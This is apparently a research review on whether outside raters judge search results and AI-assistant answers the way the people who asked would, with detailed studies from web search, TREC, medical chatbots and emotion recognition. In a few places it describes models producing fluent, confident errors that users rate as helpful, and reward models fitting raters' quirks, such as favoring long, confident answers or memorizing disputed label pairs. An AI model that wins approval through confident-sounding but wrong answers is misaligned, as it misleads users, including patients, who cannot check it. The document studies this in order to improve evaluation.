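A much larger comparison comes from web search, where companies have long paid outside raters to judge results. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked a pool of Google's paid assessors in the United States to look through their own search histories. Over 19 weeks, each assessor had seven chances to submit a query they had originally typed for personal reasons. This produced 23,530 queries with known owners.

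The researchers then ran six experiments in which an assessor saw a query and two sets of ten search results, side by side. Assessors were told to pick the side "you would prefer if you were the user issuing the query", but could also report no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five randomly chosen assessors from the same pool. Nothing on the screen indicated whose query it was.

In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set worse, relying on the principle that Google's ranking is, on average, better than any rearrangement of it. Choosing the better set scored +1, having no preference scored 0 and choosing the worse set scored −1. Owners had the higher average score in all five experiments. The researchers also calculated how many assessments each group would have needed to show that the better set was better.

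| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Owners needed | Others needed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Result 1, then 12 to 20 | Result 1, then 42 to 50 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Google's top ten | Top ten, with two higher results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | Google's top ten | Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 | Result 1, then 12 to 20 | Same, with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
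| 5 | Google's top ten | Top ten for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

These savings look larger than the differences in judgment behind them. The number of assessments needed is roughly (1.96 s/m)², where m is the average score and s is the standard deviation. Because this number falls with the square of the average score, a 41% saving requires owners to score only about 30% higher, if the spread is similar. The savings are also reported without margins of error, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

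The difference between owners and others was statistically significant in experiments 1, 2, 5 and 6, but not in 3 and 4. In experiment 1, owners made about as many wrong choices as the others but were less likely to say they had no preference. In experiment 5, where the worse set came from a shortened query, owners, who would know whether the missing word mattered, made fewer wrong choices.

Experiment 6 tested a change Google was considering to its search algorithm, so nobody knew in advance which set of results was better. Outside assessors had earlier judged the change fairly negatively, while measurements of live users had been much more neutral, and the owners were also neutral. This result is the closest to a developer's problem, since the outside assessors' ratings might have led Google to reject a change that users didn't mind. But Chouldechova and Mease could not disclose the change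 or the live data, and they concede that readers have little reason to find the argument convincing.

Memory may explain part of the owners' advantage. They had all typed their queries into Google before, and in experiments 2, 3 and 5 the better set was Google's normal top ten, which they might have recognized. The two largest savings, 41% and 44%, come from these experiments. Experiment 1 avoids the problem because neither set resembled the usual first page. The difference there was still significant, though the saving was smaller, at 21%. Recognition also can't have helped much in experiment 3, where owners needed as many assessments as everyone else.

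Other features of the design may hide some of the owners' advantage. A set that is better on average can be worse for a particular person, and an owner who correctly chose the "worse" set lost a point. Chouldechova and Mease also told assessors that others would see their queries and encouraged them to leave out anything very personal or confidential. Owners' extra knowledge is probably greatest for such queries, for example those about a diagnosis or a divorce.

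The sample also had about half the spelling error rate of ordinary searches, possibly because people picked the corrected version of a query from their history. Many assignments went unfinished, and only 39% to 55% of the queries in each experiment had labels from both the owner and at least one other assessor. A developer who repeats the exercise with an AI assistant should expect similar losses and compare the remaining requests with a random sample of real ones.

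### Wrong labels and correct rankings

Older research on search suggests that it hardly matters who does the judging. It comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs to compare search systems. An assessor writes a description of something to search for, called a topic, and later judges which documents are relevant to it. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether the systems' ranking depended on the assessor. For each topic at the fourth conference, two other assessors rejudged a sample of the documents, up to 200 that the original assessor had found relevant and 200 that the original assessor had not.

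The assessors disagreed a lot, with their judgments overlapping by only around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Parry and colleagues. The rankings of the systems still barely changed. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. NIST gives an average tau of 0.938 between rankings based on different sets of judgments, so about 97% of the pairs of systems kept their order. Voorhees concluded that comparisons between systems were stable, and Chouldechova and Mease read her results as showing that these comparisons didn't substantially depend on whether the assessors had written the requests themselves.

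A ranking can survive bad labels because it averages over many of them. Suppose requesters prefer system X to system Y on 60% of requests, and outside raters get 30% of the labels wrong at random. X then wins

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

of the outside labels. Almost a third of the labels are wrong, but X still comes first. Its lead shrinks from 20 points to 8, so a developer needs about six times as many labels to detect it. Chouldechova and Mease's finding that outsiders needed more assessments to reach the same conclusion fits this pattern.

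The averaging fails when the errors favor one system. Suppose requesters prefer X on only 45 of 100 requests. Outside raters again get 30 wrong, but they choose X on 25 where the requester preferred Y, and Y on only 5 where the requester preferred X. X now wins 45 + 25 − 5 = 65 of the labels and moves from second place to first. This could happen if X writes long, confident answers that impress people who don't have to use them. Raters and requesters agree 70% of the time in both examples, so a developer needs to know the direction of the errors as well as their number.

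Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, found a milder version of this. They compared task experts who had created the search topics, task experts who had not, and people who were neither experts nor topic creators. Agreement between these groups was low, and system scores and rankings changed in small but consistent ways depending on who judged. The researchers thought the third group might be able to substitute for topic creators if developers compared systems cautiously, but they preferred topic creators. Chouldechova and Mease recount that topic creators in this study agreed more with the other experts than with the non-experts, so expertise seems to partly make up for not having created the topic.

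The TREC result may not apply directly to AI assistants. TREC's outside assessors knew far more about what the author wanted than many raters of AI responses do. In one set of topics that Voorhees studied, the titles averaged fewer than 3 words but came with descriptions of about 20 words and narratives of about 65. Many requests to an assistant come with no explanation. TREC's assessors also created topics as part of their work, as crowdworkers did when they invented requests for Anthropic, so they may have had little personal use for the documents.

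Parry and colleagues removed the first of these differences by using Bing queries with no descriptions. Rankings based on the new judgments still had a tau of about 0.88 to 0.90 with the official ranking, so about 94% to 95% of pairs of systems kept their order. But the order was less stable for some newer systems, especially those that used large language models or had learned from them, and some dropped noticeably. Parry and colleagues suspect that repeatedly developing a system against the same official labels can fit it to how the official judges interpreted the queries.

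The researchers also scored the human judges as if they were search systems. They ranked the documents by the new judgments and graded that ranking with the official ones. The best combination of human judgments scored 0.81 out of 1, and leading systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might have learned the official judges' preferences rather than become more useful. Similarly, if a developer tests an assistant trained with RLHF using raters similar to those who supplied its training labels, those raters may prefer it for habits it learned from the labels.

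Labels for training a reward model also have to meet a higher standard than labels for ranking systems. NIST defended the TREC method by arguing that differences between judges matter only if they change the comparison between systems, but a reward model has to score individual answers. Random errors may partly cancel out across similar requests, but if outside raters always prefer detailed recipes to microwave meals, the model will learn that preference.

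### The same question with language models

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced a framework called HALIE and compared the judgments of people who used language models with those of people who only read the output. The models are old, but the study shows how the two kinds of judgment can differ.

In one task, 39 crowdworkers edited news summaries written by one of four models, and 18 other workers then rated a sample of the original summaries. The two groups favored different models. The editors gave TextDavinci the highest score for helpfulness, 4.2 out of 5, and changed its summaries least. They changed the summaries from TextBabbage, a smaller model, the most. The second group judged 65% of TextDavinci's summaries to be consistent with the article, compared with 89% of TextBabbage's, and scored TextBabbage slightly higher for relevance.

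TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles, which probably helped with consistency but could leave an editor with more to rewrite. The study can't isolate the effect of being the user, because the editors rated how helpful the tool was while the outside workers rated consistency, relevance and coherence. The researchers also assigned the articles, so the editors had no need of their own for a summary. A paired comparison would ask both groups the same question, ideally about articles the users wanted summarized.

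Another task gives a reason to be careful with users' own judgments. Lee and colleagues had 350 workers solve crosswords with a model as a chat partner. Users rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models in all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters in only one. In another puzzle, they did worse than users of the older-style models. Users of TextBabbage had the lowest accuracy overall, at 47% of letters, but rated it more helpful than two models whose users got 55% and 56%.

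Lee and colleagues suggest that fluent, confident mistakes can seem helpful. When one user working on a crossword asked which vice president had resigned, TextDavinci answered Richard Nixon, who resigned as president. The user wants the right answer but usually can't tell whether it is right when reading it. When a request has a checkable result, developers should compare both requesters' and outside raters' labels with that result. Closing the gap between the two sets of labels wouldn't improve them if the requesters were wrong.

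### Correcting a large set of outside labels

Suppose the developer who compared assistants A and B on 400 shared requests also has 10,000 labels from outside raters on other requests of the same kind, and A won 62% of them. The usual margin of error is only 1 point, but it describes uncertainty about outside raters' preferences, not requesters'. On the shared requests, outside raters chose A 61% of the time and requesters chose it 52% of the time.

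Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a suitable correction in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. They designed it for scientists who have many cheap predictions from a machine-learning model and a few careful measurements. Outside labels can take the place of the predictions, with requester labels as the measurements. The plain version starts with the result from the large set and adds the average difference on the shared set:

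$$62\% + (52\% - 61\%) = 53\%$$

The margin of error has two parts, one for each set:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2356}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.2919}{400}} \approx 0.054$$

The variance of a single outside label is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. The difference between a requester's label and an outsider's is +1 or −1 on the 30% of pairs where they disagree and 0 on the rest. Its average is −0.09, so its variance is 0.30 − 0.09² = 0.2919.

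The corrected result is 53%, plus or minus 5.4 points. The 400 requester labels alone would have given 52%, plus or minus 4.9 points. The plain correction is less precise because the difference between the two groups' labels has a higher variance than the requester's label by itself (0.2496). When the result is nearly even, as it is here, this happens once the groups disagree on more than about a quarter of the pairs.

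A tuned version, which Angelopoulos and two colleagues published later in 2023 as PPI++, avoids this by using only part of the information from the outside labels:

$$\text{estimate} = 52\% + \lambda\,(62\% - 61\%)$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the outside labels. The best value depends on how closely the two kinds of label move together. Requesters and outsiders both chose A on 41.5% of the shared pairs. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have done so on 0.52 × 0.61 = 31.7%, so the covariance is the difference, 0.098. The best λ is this covariance divided by the variance of an outside label, with a small adjustment for the sizes of the two sets:

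$$\lambda = \frac{0.098}{(1 + 400/10{,}000)\times 0.238} \approx 0.40$$

| Method | Share preferring A | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 outside labels alone | 62.0% | 1.0 points, around what outsiders prefer |
| 400 requester labels alone | 52.0% | 4.9 points |
| Plain correction | 53.0% | 5.4 points |
| Tuned correction | 52.4% | 4.5 points |

The tuned result is between about 48% and 57%, so the developer can no longer claim that requesters prefer A.

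With requester labels alone, the developer would need about 473 to get a margin of 4.5 points, so the 10,000 outside labels are worth about 73 further requester labels. The first 1,000 outside labels are worth about 52, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 77, so collecting more than 10,000 would add almost nothing. If outsiders and requesters disagreed on only 10% of the pairs, with the same overall shares for A, the 10,000 outside labels would be worth about 690 requester labels and the margin would fall to 3.0 points. A small paired study can therefore also help a developer decide which kind of label to buy next.

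The method depends on the shared requests being a random sample from the same population as the large set. If people volunteer only their least personal requests, the correction will be right for those requests but may be wrong for the rest. The outside raters must also work under the same instructions in both sets. If one requester supplies many pairs, those labels are not independent, so the developer should calculate the margin by requester instead of by label.

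An overall correction can also hide differences between topics. Outsiders might match requesters well on programming questions but badly on personal advice. To detect this, the developer needs enough shared pairs on each topic. Splitting the 400 evenly among ten topics leaves 40 for each, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points from the requester labels alone. It is usually better to choose a few important topics in advance and collect more labels for those.

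None of this identifies which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and a reward model trains on the labels one by one. In principle, the developer can apply the same correction to the quantity that training minimizes. The developer calculates the average loss on the outside labels, then adds the average loss on the shared requests with requester labels and subtracts the average loss on them with outside labels. Where the two labels agree, the added and subtracted losses cancel. Where they disagree, the Bradley-Terry formula reduces the difference to

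$$-\big(r(\text{requester's choice}) - r(\text{outsider's choice})\big)$$

This term falls without limit as the score gap grows. A large reward model could memorize the 120 disputed pairs and give them enormous score gaps without learning anything useful about other requests. The correction is safer when it estimates only a few numbers, such as how much extra credit outsiders give for length or a confident tone. The developer can estimate these from the shared pairs, use them to adjust the reward model's scores, and test the result on requester labels not used in the estimate.

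## Health questions: choosing between clinicians, patients and lay raters

For most requests, a developer can treat the requester's choice as the standard and adjust outside raters' labels toward it. Health questions need a different arrangement because the person asking often can't tell whether an answer is right. A clinician can judge whether the medical information is accurate and how soon somebody needs care. The patient can judge whether they understood the answer, felt heard and could act on it. Lay raters, who have neither medical training nor the patient's symptoms, mostly judge fluency and tone. A single label for the "better" answer mixes these judgments.

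### Professionals reading other people's questions

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with physicians' replies to 195 patient questions from a public Reddit forum. Licensed health professionals made 585 evaluations, three for each question, and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of them, according to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They also rated its answers higher for quality and empathy. The people who had posted the questions did not rate the answers, so the empathy scores measure how empathetic the answers seemed to professionals reading someone else's exchange.

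*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and empathy. The researchers coded the answers' content and found that the chatbot's had more validation, more praise for seeking help and more structure than the physicians', and seemed less hurried. Readers can notice these qualities without knowing whether the advice is correct. Participants also gave higher empathy scores to answers they believed a physician had written, whoever actually wrote them, which is a good reason to hide authorship from raters.

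ChatGPT did much worse on harder questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals, mostly physicians, submitted complex questions about drug treatment. Evaluators found factual errors three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers as in physicians'.

Newer models have done well on Reddit questions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers in ten domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro got over 90% favorable ratings in nine domains and GPT-5 in seven, while replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians got at least 45% unfavorable ratings in nine. The physicians' replies were probably easy to beat, though, because physicians may write differently on a public forum than to their own patients.

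### Two views of the same consultation

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's experimental system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Actors played patients in 149 scripted scenarios. For each scenario, an actor had one text conversation with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actor and a specialist in the relevant field then rated both conversations.

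The actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 24 of 26 measures, and the specialists did so on 28 of 32. The specialists saw no significant difference on whether the advice to escalate care was appropriate, whether it avoided inappropriate treatment, whether the follow-up plan was appropriate, and whether the text was free of invented facts. All four measures were on a form that only the specialists filled in. The actors' ratings alone would have shown AMIE ahead on nearly every measure, but would have left out several of the measures most relevant to safety.

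Both groups had advantages that ordinary raters lack. The specialists could see the correct diagnosis, and the actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners. The researchers acknowledge that these actors may describe symptoms with more structure and detail than many patients would.

The two kinds of rater differed more clearly in a later test by video. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, had 15 professional actors play 100 scenarios with AMIE and with ten primary care physicians. Another 20 physicians scored AMIE higher from the recordings for empathy (82% against 71%) and for building a relationship (80% against 69%). The actors reported no significant difference in empathy. They leaned toward the physicians on rapport and partnership, though not significantly, and preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining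 their condition.

A developer with only the evaluators' labels would have recorded a clear advantage in empathy for AMIE that the actors playing patients didn't report. AMIE may still have been as empathetic as the evaluators thought, because a real difference can fail to reach significance in 100 scenarios. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since actors said in interviews that AMIE was thorough and unhurried but that they preferred the physicians' natural conversational rhythm. The comparison may also have been unfair to the physicians, whom the researchers asked to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face.

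In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) also tested AMIE with real patients, recruiting 100 people who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment, while a physician monitored the chat for safety. Patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes toward AI improved.

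Eight weeks after the appointments, physicians used the medical records to establish a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had attended. This diagnosis was in AMIE's list for 90% of them, and first for 56%. In 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so even this check sometimes relied on a physician's judgment.

A panel of physicians also compared AMIE's treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without being told which was which. The panel found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The researchers never showed patients AMIE's plans, so the patients' satisfaction scores could not have reflected these differences. That seems a missed opportunity, since patients know better than a panel whether a plan is practical for them, for example whether they can take three mornings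 off work for tests.

### How often physicians agree

Clinicians are the right people to judge accuracy and urgency, but they sometimes disagree, so one clinician's label does not settle the question. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, includes 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which were judged by exactly two physicians. HealthBench's developers report lower agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because their measure gives extra weight to the less common "not met" judgments.

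Much of the physicians' raw agreement of around 78% could be due to chance. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two physicians choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.37.

Physicians disagreed more often where an error could be serious. They disagreed on 25.8% of judgments about emergency referrals and 30.0% of judgments about seeking more context, compared with 19.2% of judgments about how an answer expressed uncertainty.

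Choosing stricter or more lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual graders, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no benefit from having physicians grade within their own specialty, but this is weak evidence against hiring specialists because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

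### Lay trust in inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested what people without medical training can detect. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low, and used 30 of each in their experiments, along with 30 doctors' answers.

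In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. In another experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing their source.

| Average lay rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
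| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers scored about the same as the doctors' answers, and none of the differences between these two groups in the table was statistically significant. Participants also found the AI's answers easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate. One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". This answer is shorter than the doctor's and sounds suitably careful, and a lay rater has no obvious way to tell that it misses the point.

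The paper's title somewhat overstates the evidence. An answer could count as low accuracy because three of four physicians had marked "maybe", and those physicians knew that an AI had written it. When six other physicians rated the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been no less accurate than the doctors' answers, which would make the lay raters' mistake smaller than it seems.

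The participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves. Shekar and colleagues told them to imagine being the patient, but acknowledge that participants lacked a real patient's knowledge of the condition and emotional investment in the answer. GPT-3 is also an old model. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make lay ratings even less useful for judging accuracy because the remaining errors would be harder to spot.

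### Good answers and poor decisions

Excellent clinicians can approve answers that don't help the people who receive them. The best evidence is a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that could arise at home, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each scenario.

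The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each did up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

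Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

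| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, including recommending the Australian emergency number.

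Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists had an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

Common tests of medical AI would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam-style questions, from a set of 236 about the same conditions, where people using them scored under 20% on the scenarios. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on a scenario predicted real people's results weakly at best.

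The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. The models date from 2024, and a current one may ask more of the questions that a doctor would. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would close the gap with real users. Finding out would require running the test again with people.

### Why ratings of finished answers miss this

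If a clinician had rated this study's model replies in an ordinary labeling queue, and a participant had left out the stiff neck, the clinician would have seen a message about a headache and a sensible reply to it. Learning about a person's circumstances can change how a rater scores an answer's safety, but this clinician would never have learned about them.

Suppose the reply lists migraine, tension headache and meningitis, and meningitis is correct. The clinician can reasonably approve it. The participant reads the same list, decides on migraine and stays at home, but the clinician rated only the text that came before that decision. A clinician who approved every conversation in which the model named a relevant condition would approve roughly twice as many conversations as those in which the participant ended up naming one.

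A clinician's preference label can reward a reply that serves patients less well. A clinician may prefer a reply that lists six possible conditions to one that lists two because it is more complete, while a worried reader may find the longer list harder to use.

Asking participants whether they liked the answer wouldn't solve this either, because someone who wrongly concludes they have a migraine may still be satisfied. Developers have to record what participants decide to do and compare it with what clinicians think they should have done. Giving clinicians the full scenario along with the conversation would help them notice what the participant left out, but they would still need the participant's decision to know what the answer led to.

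### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Some health questions also depend on what the patient values. A clinician can estimate the chance that a treatment will work, but not whether the patient would accept its side effects for that chance. Research on surrogates, who make medical decisions for patients who can't, suggests how well other people can judge what a patient would want.

In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The review covered 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired responses, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. Over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making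 is inadequate* reports that surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than legally assigned relatives, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

Later work found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. One small study in that review did link earlier discussion with better predictions, so talking may sometimes help. *Prediction of life-story narrative* also describes another review, which found that surrogates did better when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. Outside raters might benefit from the same instruction, though they know far less about the person.

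Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, mainly because nearly everyone wanted it. Five patients would have refused the drug, and surrogates predicted only one of those refusals. A developer who measures how well raters predict patients' choices should measure this separately for patients who want something unusual.

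Clinicians also have trouble knowing what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time, though poor record-keeping may explain some of the gap. If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, a developer shouldn't expect a stranger who has only two sentences of text to know whether a patient would accept a risky operation.

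### When raters may not skip

In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini had been given new instructions. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Previously, they could skip a request they lacked the expertise to judge, such as a specialized question about cardiology, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Under the new instructions, quoted by Android Authority, contractors were to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip requests that were missing a lot of information or contained harmful content that required special consent.

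One contractor objected that this could reduce accuracy, because skipping had let difficult requests go to people who knew more. Google replied that its raters do a wide range of tasks across its products and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Ratings can still affect a product indirectly, for instance if a company uses them to choose which version to release, but the reports don't show how Google used these ratings.

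Telling raters to rate only the parts they understand is reasonable if the form has a separate score for each part. A contractor who knows nothing about the heart can still tell that an answer about cardiology is badly organized. If the form has only an overall score, the contractor's opinion of the organization becomes the label for the whole answer. The contractor can explain this in a note, but the note helps only if somebody reads it before using the label.

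### Dividing the work on one question

Suppose a man writes, "My mother is 78 and hit her head on a cupboard this morning. She says she's fine. Does she need to see anyone?" He doesn't mention that she takes a blood thinner, because he doesn't know that it makes bleeding inside the skull more likely. Answer A is warm, explains that most bumps heal by themselves and lists nine warning signs. Answer B asks whether she takes a blood thinner or passed out, and tells him to take her to an emergency department now if either is true.

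Clinicians should judge whether the facts are correct and whether the answer would be safe for the different people who could have sent this message. Clinicians don't know about the blood thinner either, but they know to ask about it, so they would probably reject A. The developer should get at least three independent opinions, since physicians often disagree about emergency referrals. If they disagree about how urgent the case is, the developer should hold back the answer until more clinicians have reviewed it.

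The son can say whether he understood the answer and felt taken seriously. He should also write down what he will do next, and when. If he reads A and writes "keep an eye on her", the developer learns what he would do after reading A, which his rating would not have shown. Nobody should run this test on a real son with an answer that clinicians have rejected. Volunteers can play the son instead, after reading a description of the mother's life that includes the blood thinner among other details. Some of them will forget to mention it.

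The mother is the beneficiary, and only she can say whether she is willing to spend the day in a hospital. If her son answers for her, the developer should record his answer as a guess.

Lay raters can read an answer once, put it away, and write down its instructions to the son, which is more useful here than choosing a favorite. If many of them miss the instruction to go now, the wording needs work even though the medicine is correct. They can also say whether the tone is cold or alarming, but their form shouldn't include a question about which answer is more accurate.

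The developer then has to combine these judgments, and averaging them would be a mistake. Suppose that, out of 5, A gets 2 from clinicians, 5 from people playing the son and 5 from lay raters, while B gets 5, 3 and 3. A has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.7, although it could leave the mother at home with a bleed. A safer method is to drop every answer that fails the clinicians' check. The developer can then choose among the rest by what people do after reading them, and use those people's ratings to settle close cases. A third answer should beat B if it asks the same two questions more kindly and leads more people to take the mother to the hospital when they should.

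## Judging replies to people who write about their feelings

When somebody writes to an assistant about feeling lonely or being furious with their sister, they know more about the feeling than an outside rater, who has to infer it from the text. A rater who mistakes anger for sadness may prefer a consoling reply to one that takes the complaint seriously. In the available studies, outsiders were poor at identifying a writer's emotions and at predicting what a person thought of a conversation. The writer's own opinion can also mislead, because a reply can feel supportive while encouraging a mistaken belief about somebody else.

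### Recognizing what a writer feels

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload some of their own posts from the past year. The users marked every emotion they thought each of their posts expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". This produced 729 usable posts, more than half of which had images.

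Six other people then labeled each post, using the same screenshot and list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the author in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labeled every post. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels.

They scored the match with F1, which combines precision (the share of the emotions named by the raters that the author had also chosen) and recall (the share of the author's emotions that the raters found). It is 1 when the two lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. One author, for example, introduced a pet dove called Toki and labeled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A rater who chose love and joy would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3, so

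$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3}}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}} = 0.4$$

Li and colleagues calculated these scores for each emotion and then took the macro average, which gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones.

| Majority vote of | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
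| Raters dissimilar to the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models were no more precise than the similar raters, but they found many more of the emotions that authors reported. Similar raters did about as well as the models, or better, on grief and sadness, two of the emotions that matter most when someone wants support.

In one comparison, the majority vote of raters demographically dissimilar to the author included none of the author's chosen emotions on at least half the posts. Voting makes the raters look less accurate than they were, because an emotion counted only if two of the three raters picked it from a list of 28. When raters were scored individually, similar raters had an average F1 of 0.30 and dissimilar raters 0.28, so matching raters to authors by demographics helped only a little.

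Outsiders did well when the author had named the feeling, with a word like "happy" or a phrase like "thank you". They did badly on posts with few emotional words, like the one about Toki, on Reddit comments shown without the rest of the discussion, and on posts that sounded emotional but that their authors had marked "neutral".

These scores probably exaggerate the problem for someone rating replies. A rater who picks joy where the author chose excitement loses points, although the same cheerful reply would suit both. The authors' labels are also imperfect. Some authors labeled posts they had written months earlier, and Li and colleagues suspected that a few of the labels were spurious. The authors didn't label their posts a second time, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been. People who ask an assistant for help may also describe their feelings more openly than people posting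 for an audience.

### Predicting how a conversation felt

A rater who gets the emotion wrong might still recognize a good reply. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, came closer to testing this, using 1,920 conversations between people and four chatbots. Each participant acted out an assigned emotion and situation in a short conversation, then rated the chatbot overall and on qualities such as empathy and likability. Svikhnushina and Pu paid other people to read the same conversations and fill in the same form, with three readers for each task.

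For individual conversations, the readers' ratings correlated only 0.32 with the participants' ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 correlated 0.58. The readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating.

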